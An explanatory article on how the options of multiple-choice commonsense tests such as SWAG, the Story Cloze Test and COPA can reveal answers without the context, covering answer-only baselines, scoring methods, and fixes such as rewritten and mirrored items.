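# Adversarial filtering and distractor design in multiple-choice commonsense tests

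## How the options of a multiple-choice test can give away the answer

Multiple-choice commonsense tests measure whether a language model, a program trained to predict text, can draw everyday conclusions, such as that someone who sits down at a piano will probably play it. Each question describes a situation, and the model has to pick the right continuation or answer from a short list. Researchers like the format because a program can grade it, but the options themselves can contain clues. A model that has learned how right and wrong options tend to differ can score well without reading the situation, and its score then measures something other than common sense. Since 2018, test makers have tried several fixes, including adversarial filtering, which replaces wrong answers that a classifier can recognise with ones it can't.

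The following item comes from SWAG, a test of 113,000 questions that Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built from video captions.

- Context: "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She"
- Distractor: "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll."
- Distractor: "smiles with someone as the music plays."
- Distractor: "is in the crowd, watching the dancers."
- Key: "nervously sets her fingers on the keys."

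The context is everything in an item that comes before the options, which here is a full sentence and the first word of the next. The key is the option the test makers count as correct, and the distractors are the ones they count as wrong. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

### Why right and wrong options differ

The correct option and the distractors seldom come from the same source. In SWAG, the correct ending is the second of two consecutive captions, so it describes something that happened. No collection of wrong next sentences exists, so a language model wrote the distractors. Other test makers pay people to write both kinds of option, but the instructions differ, since one asks for a sensible ending and the other for a wrong one. Even that difference is enough to leave traces in the writing. In the Story Cloze Test, where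 a model chooses the ending of a four-sentence story, the same worker wrote both endings of each pair. Yet *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) reports a classifier that picked the right ending 72.4% of the time without the story as input.

Any statistical difference between keys and distractors can help a test-taker beat chance without seeing the context. Suppose that keys follow one distribution over texts, P, and distractors another, Q, and that the options of an item are drawn independently. The best strategy without the context is to pick the option x with the highest ratio P(x)/Q(x), which measures how much more typical x is of keys than of distractors. This strategy does no better than chance only if P and Q are identical. For example, if one distractor in five on a four-option test contains a word that no key contains, eliminating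 the options with that word and guessing among the rest gives an accuracy of about 31%, compared with 25% by chance. If half of the distractors contain the word, accuracy rises to about 47%.

Researchers call an unintended pattern like this an artefact. It can be an option's length, a favourite verb or a missing article. It can also lie in the list as a whole, even when no single option looks suspicious. In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a list with styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A guesser who looks for the odd one out picks the can, because it is the only drink, and gets the correct answer. A more thoughtful guesser might notice that the other three do not degrade, conclude that the question was about recycling and choose the can for that reason, much as a student who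 half knows a subject would.

### Answer-only accuracy

Answer-only accuracy is a model's accuracy when it is given the options without the context. (Papers also use the terms ending-only, choices-only, blind and zero-prompt.) If every item depended on its context, this accuracy would be near chance. How far it exceeds chance indicates how much the options give away, at least to that model.

One way to measure how much the options give away is to train a classifier on the options alone. The experimenter labels each option as right or wrong and fits a model to the labels. The classifier then scores each option in new items, and the highest-scoring option counts as its answer. Very simple features can suffice. Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,366 endings, using sentence length, short sequences of words and sequences of four characters.

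The other way is to prompt a language model that is already trained. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the question from the usual multiple-choice prompt but kept the four lettered options and the request for an answer. They put 5 to 25 solved examples first, also without their questions, which gave the models some chance to learn a test's patterns, though far less than a trained classifier gets. A reply other than one of the four letters earned 0.25 points, the expected score of a random guess. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) ran their models once with the context removed and once with the filler text "Lorem ipsum" in its place.

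Training detects regularities in a test, including ones peculiar to it, while prompting measures how well a particular model can use the options without being trained on that test. Either score is a lower bound on how much the options give away, because a weak classifier or a poor prompt can miss clues that a better one would find. High scores also need careful interpretation. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that some models worked out the missing question from the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found no sign that 12 models relied on such shortcuts when they were given the question.

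### Scoring a language model

A classifier scores each option, but a language model produces text, which evaluators turn into a choice by either likelihood scoring or letter scoring.

Likelihood scoring relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The evaluator places an option y, made of n tokens, after the context x and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

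$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to each option's tokens and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Each further token lowers the total, so short options have an advantage. To compensate, evaluators often divide the total by the number of tokens or characters. They can also divide the option's probability by the probability it has without the context. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that no single correction works best on every test, and their proposed standard for such evaluations, *OLMES*, prescribes one for each test.

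Dividing by the probability without the context bears directly on answer-only accuracy, because the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The term log p(y) is the score the option would get with no context, and the ratio measures what the context adds. Plain likelihood scoring therefore includes the answer-only preference in the full score, whether it helps or hurts. This can lower accuracy considerably. When Schwartz and colleagues trained a small language model on stories and used p(ending | story) to choose between Story Cloze endings, it was right 55% of the time. With the ratio p(ending | story)/p(ending), the same model was right 67.7% of the time.

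In letter scoring, the evaluator puts the context and all the options into one prompt, labels the options A, B, C and D, and takes the model's letter as its answer. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, favoured this method, arguing that likelihood scoring confuses how natural a sentence is with how correct it is. If the task is to recognise a line from *Macbeth*, the genuine line may score lower than a wrong one because Shakespeare's English is rare. Letter scoring also lets a model compare the options. But the model must be able to connect letters with options, and some cannot. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, answered "A" to one question when A stood for pizza, and "A" again after the experimenters reordered the options so that A stood for French beans. On 500 Story Cloze items, GPT-3 scored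 76.4% with the best variant of likelihood scoring and 70.8% with letters. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, scored 84.0% and 97.4% respectively.

Both methods remain in use. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models trained only to predict text, while evaluators normally check the written answers of models that were later trained as assistants. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial services do not disclose the probabilities, so evaluators can use only the written answer. The experiments in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, used likelihoods for models with downloadable weights and written answers for closed models.

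The scoring method affects which clues can give away the answer. Likelihood scoring rates each option separately, so the correct answer can score highest because it sounds more natural than clumsy distractors, but it gains nothing from being unlike the other options. Letter scoring shows the model all the options together, so the model can compare them. An answer-only score from one method is therefore a poor baseline for a score from the other.

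### The precedent from natural language inference

Some of the clearest early measurements come from a related task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), leaves it open (neutral) or rules it out (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large collection from Stanford, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. So each label had its own writing instruction, much as keys and distractors do in a multiple-choice test.

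Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier uses the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence and ignores the rest of the word order. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, against 34.3% for always giving the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

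The workers' habits account for much of this. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said the people in it were sleeping, which rules out nearly every activity. To write something that followed from the caption, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, often because the worker had added a reason or a purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample hypotheses included animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

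Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural classifier on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of them, and reached 69.0% on SNLI. The largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier also gained on two of the five datasets in which people had only judged ready-made pairs. In one dataset, whose makers had used a program to swap words, bad grammar helped reveal the label. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly called entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly called not entailed. Some of its other successes did not depend on anyone's carelessness, since it could use general knowledge of the words to get right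 that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

Models that were given the premise also did much better on items whose label could be guessed without it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models, which scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on SNLI as a whole but between 69.4% and 72.7% on the items that fastText had got wrong. Those items may be harder for other reasons too, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the models relied on artefacts. The same researchers warned that deleting the easy items to fix this can create new artefacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

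### What a good distractor requires

A distractor has to be wrong given the context, plausible without it, and written like the correct answer. Guidelines for school and university examinations have similar requirements. The 19 rules that Balepur and colleagues apply in *BenchMarker* include having one right answer, making the distractors plausible and keeping the grammar of question and options consistent. Chizhov and colleagues are stricter about plausibility and say that the only reason a wrong option makes no sense should be how it relates to the context.

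The invented items below, shortened to two options, each break one requirement and keep the other two.

| Requirement broken | Context | Key | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong given the context | Marta fills the kettle and switches it on. She | takes a mug from the shelf. | takes a tea bag from the box. |
| Plausible without the context | A man kneels beside a flat bicycle tyre. He | takes a pump from his bag. | pours the road into his bag. |
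| Written like the key | The bell rings at nine and the children leave the playground. They | walk to the classroom and sit down. | walks at beach for to swim. |

The tea bag option is a false negative, a distractor that is in fact an acceptable answer, so a model that picks it loses a point despite sound reasoning. The option about pouring a road into a bag makes no sense, so a model can reject it without reading about the tyre. The option about swimming at the beach describes an ordinary activity that is wrong for children on their way to class, but its broken grammar lets a model reject it without reading about the bell. Changing it to "Walk to the beach and go swimming" would fix that item.

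Repairs are harder to make across thousands of items, because each distractor must be wrong in context but plausible on its own. An absurd ending is reliably wrong, but it can be rejected without reading the context. A writer, human or machine, who is good enough to produce fluent endings that suit the scene is liable to produce correct ones. SWAG contains both kinds of flawed distractor alongside good ones. Zellers and colleagues took 100 items that their best model had answered wrongly and asked crowd workers why the better ending was better. Of the reasons the workers chose, 53.7% were that it fitted the context better, which is what a test maker hopes for. Another 18.1% were that the worse ending was malformed, 14.4% that it was implausible in any context, and 12.0% that both endings seemed equally likely. Garbled or absurd distractors are probably more common among the items the model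 got right, which the sample leaves out, because a model can reject such distractors most easily.

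## The Story Cloze Test: choosing the ending without the story

Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) designed the Story Cloze Test to prevent shortcuts. In an earlier test, the Narrative Cloze Test, programs had to guess the missing event in a chain of events, and they had come to score well by guessing whatever was most frequent, such as "X said". *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* instead proposed a choice between two complete endings to a short story. For about a year, no published program scored above 60%. Then several groups built programs that scored more than 70% without using the story.

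### Building the test

The stories came from ROCStories, a collection written by paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first release had about 49,000 stories of five sentences each. Writers chose their own topics, but each story had to be realistic, have a clear beginning and end, and leave out anything irrelevant. No sentence could be longer than 70 characters.

To make the test items, the researchers removed the last sentence from each of 13,500 stories. A new worker read the other four sentences and wrote one right ending and one wrong ending. Each ending had to involve at least one of the story's characters and be realistic and sensible when read in isolation. The original fifth sentence does not appear in the item.

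Other workers then checked each item as two complete stories, one per ending. Three people rated each story −1, 0 or 1 for whether it made sense as a whole. The researchers kept an item only if all three gave the right ending a 1 and the wrong ending a 0. That left 3,742 items, or 28% of those written, which they split equally into a development set and a test set. People scored 100% on these items, partly because the researchers had removed every item on which the raters disagreed.

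The researchers tried nine programs on the test set. The best scored 58.5%. It was a neural network trained to represent a story's first four sentences and its fifth by similar lists of numbers. The other eight scored between 47.8% and 55.2%, and always choosing the first ending gave 51.3%. The researchers concluded that any program that did well would demonstrate some deeper understanding of stories.

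### Judging an ending by its style

Schwartz and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an ending and turns the total into a probability that the ending is right. The features were the ending's length and its short sequences of words and characters. In the word sequences, which were up to five words long, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech, so "John was happy" became a proper noun, a past-tense verb and an adjective. This hides most of what an ending is about and keeps its grammar, although the character sequences still contain pieces of the original words.

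ROCStories contains only complete, sensible stories, so it has no wrong endings to learn from. Schwartz and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on the development set, keeping a tenth of it for tuning. When it classified the test set's endings one at a time, it was right 64.5% of the time.

The classifier judged each ending separately, but the test asks for a choice between two, so the researchers added a rule. If the two labels differed, they kept both. If the labels matched, they reversed the one with the lower probability. For example, if the classifier called both endings right, with probabilities of 80% and 60%, the second became the wrong ending. If it called both wrong, with 90% and 55%, the second became the right one. The rule always picks the ending that the classifier gave the higher probability of being right. With it, accuracy rose to 72.4%.

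The classifier had no new information about either ending, but comparing two endings is easier than judging one. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) point out in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* that a program only has to tell which ending is less wrong. If the scores of right and wrong endings follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair are independent, an accuracy of 64.5% on single endings implies about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points could come from what the endings in a pair share, such as the writer and the topic, since these cancel out in a comparison.

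### The cues

In one story, a man called John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance," and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

Schwartz and colleagues published the weights of the five features most predictive of a right ending and the five most predictive of a wrong one. Eight of the ten occur in this pair. The table marks each feature as present or absent and treats "charming" as an adjective.

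| Feature | Weight | Right ending | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word ends in "ed" | +0.17 | no | yes |
| "and" | +0.15 | yes | no |
| An adjective | +0.14 | yes | yes |
| The characters "d th", as in "found this" | +0.12 | yes | no |
| Starts with a proper noun | −0.21 | no | yes |
| Ends with a singular noun | −0.17 | yes | no |
| Starts with a proper noun and a past-tense verb | −0.11 | no | yes |
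| A verb form in "-ing" | −0.11 | no | yes |
| Total | | +0.24 | −0.12 |

The real classifier had thousands of features, so this is only a rough reconstruction. It picks the right ending without any information about John's confession. No single feature determines the choice, and two of them favor the wrong ending.

Across the whole development set, right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong endings 8.47. Right endings also had more pronouns, while wrong endings more often used a name. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, found that character sequences from negations, such as "not" and "sn't", were more common in wrong endings. They also scored the endings with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. The right endings averaged 0.146 and the wrong ones 0.011, which is close to neutral.

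Many of these cues make sense as easy ways to write an ending that is wrong but not absurd. One way is to contradict the story's setup. In the wrong endings, Gina didn't want her phone any more after looking everywhere for it, and Kathy hated buying shoes after buying a great pair. Another way is to change an object. Sharma and colleagues noticed that "pizza" was common in wrong endings and suggested that workers were replacing something in the right ending with the first ordinary item they thought of.

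Word sequences labelled with their parts of speech were more useful than the cues that are easiest to describe. Sharma and colleagues trained a similar classifier that reached 69.7% accuracy with these sequences alone, but only 50.3% with length, VADER score and a measure of grammatical complexity combined. All the features together gave 71.5%. The difference in average length is very unlikely to be due to chance, but at a quarter of a word it is too small to help much in choosing between any particular pair of endings.

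### Why the precautions missed the problem

Having one worker write both endings removed differences between writers, but not the difference between the two writing tasks.

The rule that endings must be sensible in isolation probably helped. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-3 by selecting whichever ending the model rated more probable without the story. They scored between 50.9% and 52.0%, so right and wrong endings were about equally probable as pieces of English. But two sets of sentences can be equally probable on average and still differ in wording, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn the difference.

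The raters could not have caught this either, because they judged complete stories. In 2017, Cai, Tu and Gimpel had a person choose the ending without seeing the story. The person was right 78% of the time, so some of the clues were apparent to human readers too.

The nine programs used other kinds of shortcut. Most compared an ending with the story, for instance by counting shared words or matching the mood. Only one judged the endings alone, by counting search-engine results for their main events, and it scored 52.0%. None had learned from examples labelled right and wrong. Their low scores ruled out shortcuts based on word overlap or common events, but not a difference in style between right and wrong endings.

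### Dividing by the probability of the ending

To see what the story could add, Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on about 100,000 ROCStories. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 67.7% when they divided p(ending | story) by p(ending).

The division cancels whatever makes an ending improbable with or without the story, such as its length or a rare word. In an example with invented numbers, the right ending about John has eleven words and a log-probability of −40 by itself and −33 after the story. The wrong ending has six words and a log-probability of −24 by itself and −22 after the story. Plain likelihood favours the wrong ending, because −22 is higher than −33. Dividing probabilities means subtracting their logarithms, and the story raises the log-probability of the right ending by 7 and that of the wrong one by only 2, so the ratio favours the right ending.

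Bayes' rule gives another way to read the ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{ending} \mid \text{story})}{p(\text{ending})} = \frac{p(\text{story} \mid \text{ending})}{p(\text{story})}$$

Both endings follow the same story, so p(story) is the same for both, and the ending with the higher ratio is the one that makes the story more probable.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the problem with plain likelihood to competition between wordings. A language model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea, so a correct answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong answer in common ones. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A." On Story Cloze, they used a variant of the ratio, dividing by the ending's probability after a short generic prompt. This raised the accuracy of the smallest of their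 four GPT-3 models from 66.0% to 73.1% and that of the largest from 79.3% to 84.0%. Just averaging the log-probability over the tokens brought the largest model to 83.1%, so much of its gain may have come from correcting for length.

The small language model of Schwartz and colleagues was not trained on endings labelled right or wrong, so it could not learn the style of wrong endings. Its 67.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence of story understanding than the style classifier's 72.4%, even though it is lower. The researchers then added the logarithms of p(ending | story), p(ending) and their ratio to the style classifier as features. The combined system reached 75.2%, only 2.8 points more than style alone.

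### Other systems

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017, *Story Cloze Task*) entered the combined system in a contest at a workshop in Valencia in April 2017 and won. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017, *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*) report that the eight teams scored between 60.4% and 75.2%. The runner-up, from the University of Illinois, scored 74.4% by measuring how well an ending's events, emotions and topic followed from the story. Three teams found that a system could score 60% to 65% using sentiment alone.

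Other groups found that the story mattered little. Cai, Tu and Gimpel trained a neural network on the endings alone and got 72.5% accuracy, against 74.7% with the story. In *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017), Mihaylov and Frank represented each ending by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words are used. They got 70.7% from the endings alone and suspected a bias in how the workers had written the endings.

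Later models detected more cues in the endings. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) tested an older type of neural network and one built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

| System | Endings alone | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Mihaylov and Frank | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Cai, Tu and Gimpel | 72.5% | 74.7% |
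| Srinivasan and colleagues | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Cui and colleagues, older network | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Cui and colleagues, with BERT | 80.6% | 90.1% |

Adding the story raised the first five systems' scores by less than three points or lowered them. BERT gained more from the story, but its answer-only accuracy was also the highest, so the earlier figures of about 72% had understated how accurately a system can choose the ending without the story. Most of BERT's gain came from the fourth sentence. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, while removing any one of the first three lowered it by at most half a point. Srinivasan and colleagues also got their best result, 76.5%, by giving their network only the fourth sentence and the endings.

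The contest's organisers left open whether the style classifier had found an artefact of this test or something more general about how stories end. An experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that both play a part. They trained one version of their endings-only network on ROCStories, with random sentences from other stories as the wrong endings. Although its training data contained no endings written to be wrong, this version scored 60.8%, probably because it had learned that some sentences sound more like the close of a story than others. The version trained on the development set scored 72.6%. The difference of about twelve points probably comes mostly from habits specific to the workers who wrote the test.

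### How the task changed the writing

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that asking writers for a wrong ending puts them in a different frame of mind, which affects their style. They compare wrong endings with deceptive writing, which takes extra mental effort and which earlier studies found to contain fewer pronouns and more negative words. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody measured the workers' state of mind. The workers earned about ten cents for each pair of endings, so a more mundane explanation is that they used whatever quick method produced an acceptable wrong ending. Either explanation would account for the cues, and it is impossible to tell from the endings alone which is right.

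Even two sensible endings can differ if people write them under different conditions. Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier to tell the original fifth sentences from the new right endings, using equal numbers of each. It was correct 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for telling right endings from wrong ones. The original endings were longer, averaging 11 words, and had more exclamation marks. Their writers had made up the whole story, while people wrote the new right endings for someone else's story. The researchers suggest that people show more enthusiasm in their own stories.

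The classifier was most accurate, at 75.6%, when distinguishing original endings from wrong ones. On some features, new right endings fall between the other two groups. For example, starting with a proper noun is least common in original endings, more common in new right endings and most common in wrong ones. A test that used the original ending as the key and a newly written wrong ending as the distractor would therefore probably have been even easier to answer without the story, unless its makers changed the instructions.

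Better instructions to writers may make wrong answers harder to detect by style. The writers of COPA, an earlier test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, had to be as brief as possible and avoid proper names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on it, close to chance, though Schwartz and colleagues note that COPA's small size (1,000 items) may partly explain the low score. They also propose having people rate existing sentences, so that nobody has to write a wrong ending.

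Sharma and colleagues released a corrected version of the Story Cloze Test in 2018, but the original endings remain in use. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses XStoryCloze, a translated version, and scores each ending by its average log-probability per token. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of models trained on speech, uses two spoken versions. One keeps the original wrong endings, and the other replaces each with the right ending of a different story. In the second version, both options were written as right endings, so their style doesn't reveal the answer. However, the distractor is usually about something else, so a model can often reject it by recognising the topic.

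## Rewritten and mirrored items: Story Cloze 1.5 and Balanced COPA

Test makers first tried to fix options that gave away the answer by rewriting items by hand. Sharma and colleagues had workers write new Story Cloze items under stricter rules, which reduced the stylistic differences between right and wrong endings but did not remove them. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, kept the options of an older test, COPA, and wrote a second context for each pair that made the wrong option the right one. With both items in the set, the correct answer can't be identified from the options alone.

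### Two ways to collect new endings

Sharma and colleagues began with 5,000 new five-sentence stories. In their first method, one worker wrote both endings, as in the original procedure, but had to follow three new rules. Both endings had to stay within the story's subject, differ in length by at most two words, and have a similar tone where possible.

In the second method, the story's last sentence was the correct answer, and another worker made the distractor by editing that sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original length, and the worker could not just insert "not". In an invented example, "She hung the medal over her bed" might become "She threw the medal in the bin". Editing a sentence allows less freedom than writing a new one, so the distractor should keep more of the original's structure.

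The researchers' endings-only classifier, which had scored 71.5% on the original test, scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on endings from the second. The stricter writing rules had therefore barely lowered its accuracy. They covered length and tone, which had always been weak cues. The strong cues were word sequences, which a worker has no way of balancing across thousands of items.

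The same three-person check used for the original test left 1,571 items for development and 1,571 for testing, which the researchers released as Story Cloze 1.5.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives accuracy on the old and new test sets. The best earlier system used a story's events, sentiment and topic. The BERT results come from Cui and colleagues, and the others from Sharma and colleagues.

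| System | Original test | Story Cloze 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Endings-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier system | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Similarity of word vectors in story and ending | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| BERT, endings alone | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| BERT, with the story | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The endings-only classifier lost 7.1 points because the new right and wrong endings differ less in style. The gap between them in counts of word sequences, character sequences and parts of speech was about half as large as before.

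The best earlier system lost 16.8 points and scored below a classifier that is not given the story. People still scored 100%, so the new items had not become ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system had learned the biases of the old endings and did not really understand the stories. That may be too strong, because their paper does not make clear whether they retrained the system on the new items. If they did not, it may have lost some points because the new endings were of an unfamiliar kind.

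The rewriting only partly fixed the problem. The endings-only classifier fell from 21.5 points above chance to 14.4, keeping two-thirds of its advantage, and BERT, a stronger model, still scored 19 points above chance without the story. The two writing tasks still differed, since one person had written the correct ending to finish their own story and another had written the distractor to spoil it. The editing may also have added a cue. The word-vector method, which picks the ending most similar to the story, gained 5.5 points, perhaps because the editors introduced words unrelated to the story.

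Cues that a model could use do not necessarily explain its score. Li, Ding and Liu (2019), in *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT*, trained BERT first on the inference dataset MultiNLI and then on Story Cloze items. It scored 91.8% on the original test and 90.3% on version 1.5, so weakening the cues lowered its score by only 1.5 percentage points. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a similar result for natural language inference, where models given the full input correctly answered most of the items that partial-input models got wrong.

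### Single-word cues in COPA

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, dates from 2011. Half of its items are for development and half for testing. Each item has a one-sentence premise, a question about its cause or effect, and two options. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024), two of COPA's creators, describe the distractor as especially hard to write. The distractor should be related to the premise in meaning or time, so that association alone does not reveal the answer, but it must not be an obvious cause or effect.

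The style classifier of Schwartz and colleagues had scored close to chance on COPA. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the options alone, and it averaged 59.6%. They then searched the 500 development items for words that occur in one option but not in the other. These were the five most widespread:

| Word | Items where only one option has it | How often that option is the key |
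|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% |

A figure below 50% is also useful, because it marks an option to avoid. But each word helps very little. Rejecting the option with "the", and guessing when both options or neither contain it, gives 51.9% accuracy on these items. Some of the imbalances may be due to chance, which alone would favour "a" at least this strongly about one time in fourteen. RoBERTa's score is better evidence of a real pattern, because it comes from the test half, and chance imbalances in the development half would not carry over.

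### Mirrored pairs

Kavumba and colleagues did not rewrite the options. Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote a new premise for each of the 500 development items, so that the old distractor became the key. Here is one of the pairs:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The woman hummed to herself. | The woman trembled. |
| Question | What was the cause? | What was the cause? |
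| She was in a good mood. | key | distractor |
| She was nervous. | distractor | key |

Any rule that reads only the options scores exactly 50% on such a pair:

1. The options are the same in both items, so the rule picks the first option with the same probability q each time.
2. The first option is the key in one item and the distractor in the other, so the expected accuracy is [q + (1 − q)]/2 = 1/2.

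The proof holds for a model of any size and for every feature of the options, including ones nobody has thought of. Balancing single words does not guarantee this. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" have a positive label, and "very bad" and "not good" have a negative one. Each word occurs equally often under both labels, but the word pairs still determine the label.

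The guarantee holds only if both items of a pair stay in the same split. A model trained on one item and tested on the other could learn to pick whichever option had been wrong before. Kavumba and colleagues therefore never split a pair between training and validation. They also left COPA's 500 test items unchanged, so Balanced COPA stops a model from learning option cues in training but doesn't remove the cues from the test options.

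### Training on the balanced set

To see whether models had relied on the cues, the researchers divided the test items into an easy set of the 190 that the options-only RoBERTa got right in all three of its training runs and a hard set of the other 310. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa with premises included.

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
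| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Training on the full balanced set almost eliminated BERT's 12-point gap between easy and hard items, while its overall accuracy fell by only two points. BERT had used the cues but could learn much of the task without them. The improvement on hard items probably comes more from doubling the number of training items than from mirroring, because with 500 training items of either kind, the hard scores are nearly the same and mirroring mainly lowers the score on easy items.

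RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points is harder to interpret, because a 2017 system by Sasaki and colleagues had a gap of the same size. That system estimated causal links between words from a large text collection and did not train on COPA's answers, so some easy items may be easy for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

Niven and Kao (2019) had used mirroring earlier, with a very different result. Their paper, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a model picks the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. They negated each claim, which made the other assumption correct. BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored test and never scored above 53%. But they had trained it on the original items, with the cues intact, whereas Kavumba and colleagues mirrored the training items. Kavumba and colleagues also point out that the argument task is harder and that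 BERT handles negation badly.

### Cues that mirroring leaves in place

The proof covers rules that use only the options, so a cue in the premise can still give the answer away. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) builds an extreme case from SNLI. It copies each item three times, once per label, and replaces the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A model given only the hypothesis cannot beat chance on this set, but adding the premise lets it get every item right without any understanding.

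Balanced COPA could contain a milder version of this problem. Some of its new premises are stilted, such as "The shirt did not have a hole anymore." A model that recognised mirrored premises by their style could pick the option that looks like a distractor, which is the key in those items. If it recognised every mirrored premise and could identify the original key from the options alone 60% of the time, it would score 60% on the balanced set too. The experiments did not establish that models do this.

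*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) guards against a related cue in its yes-or-no questions about causes. In one pair, one question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). If every pair followed this pattern, the form of the question would reveal the answer, so the researchers added an equal number of pairs in which the same two forms have the opposite answers.

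Models can also choose an option because its words are associated with those in the premise. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, shuffled the words within each COPA option, and RoBERTa still scored 78%. Some of this score is legitimate, since "liquid", "bottle" and "poured" keep much of their combined meaning in any order. But a model can answer many items correctly without working out who did what.

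Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, tested whether models choose options by their similarity to the premise. They added the premise itself as a third option, which is always wrong because no event causes itself. BERT scored 59.3% when the third option was a random wrong one and 11.6% when it was the premise. After training on Balanced COPA, the figures were 63.3% and 13.0%. Both BERT and RoBERTa lost more accuracy to the repeated premise after balanced training than before. Han and Wang suspect that seeing each pair of options twice strengthens the models' tendency to match by similarity.

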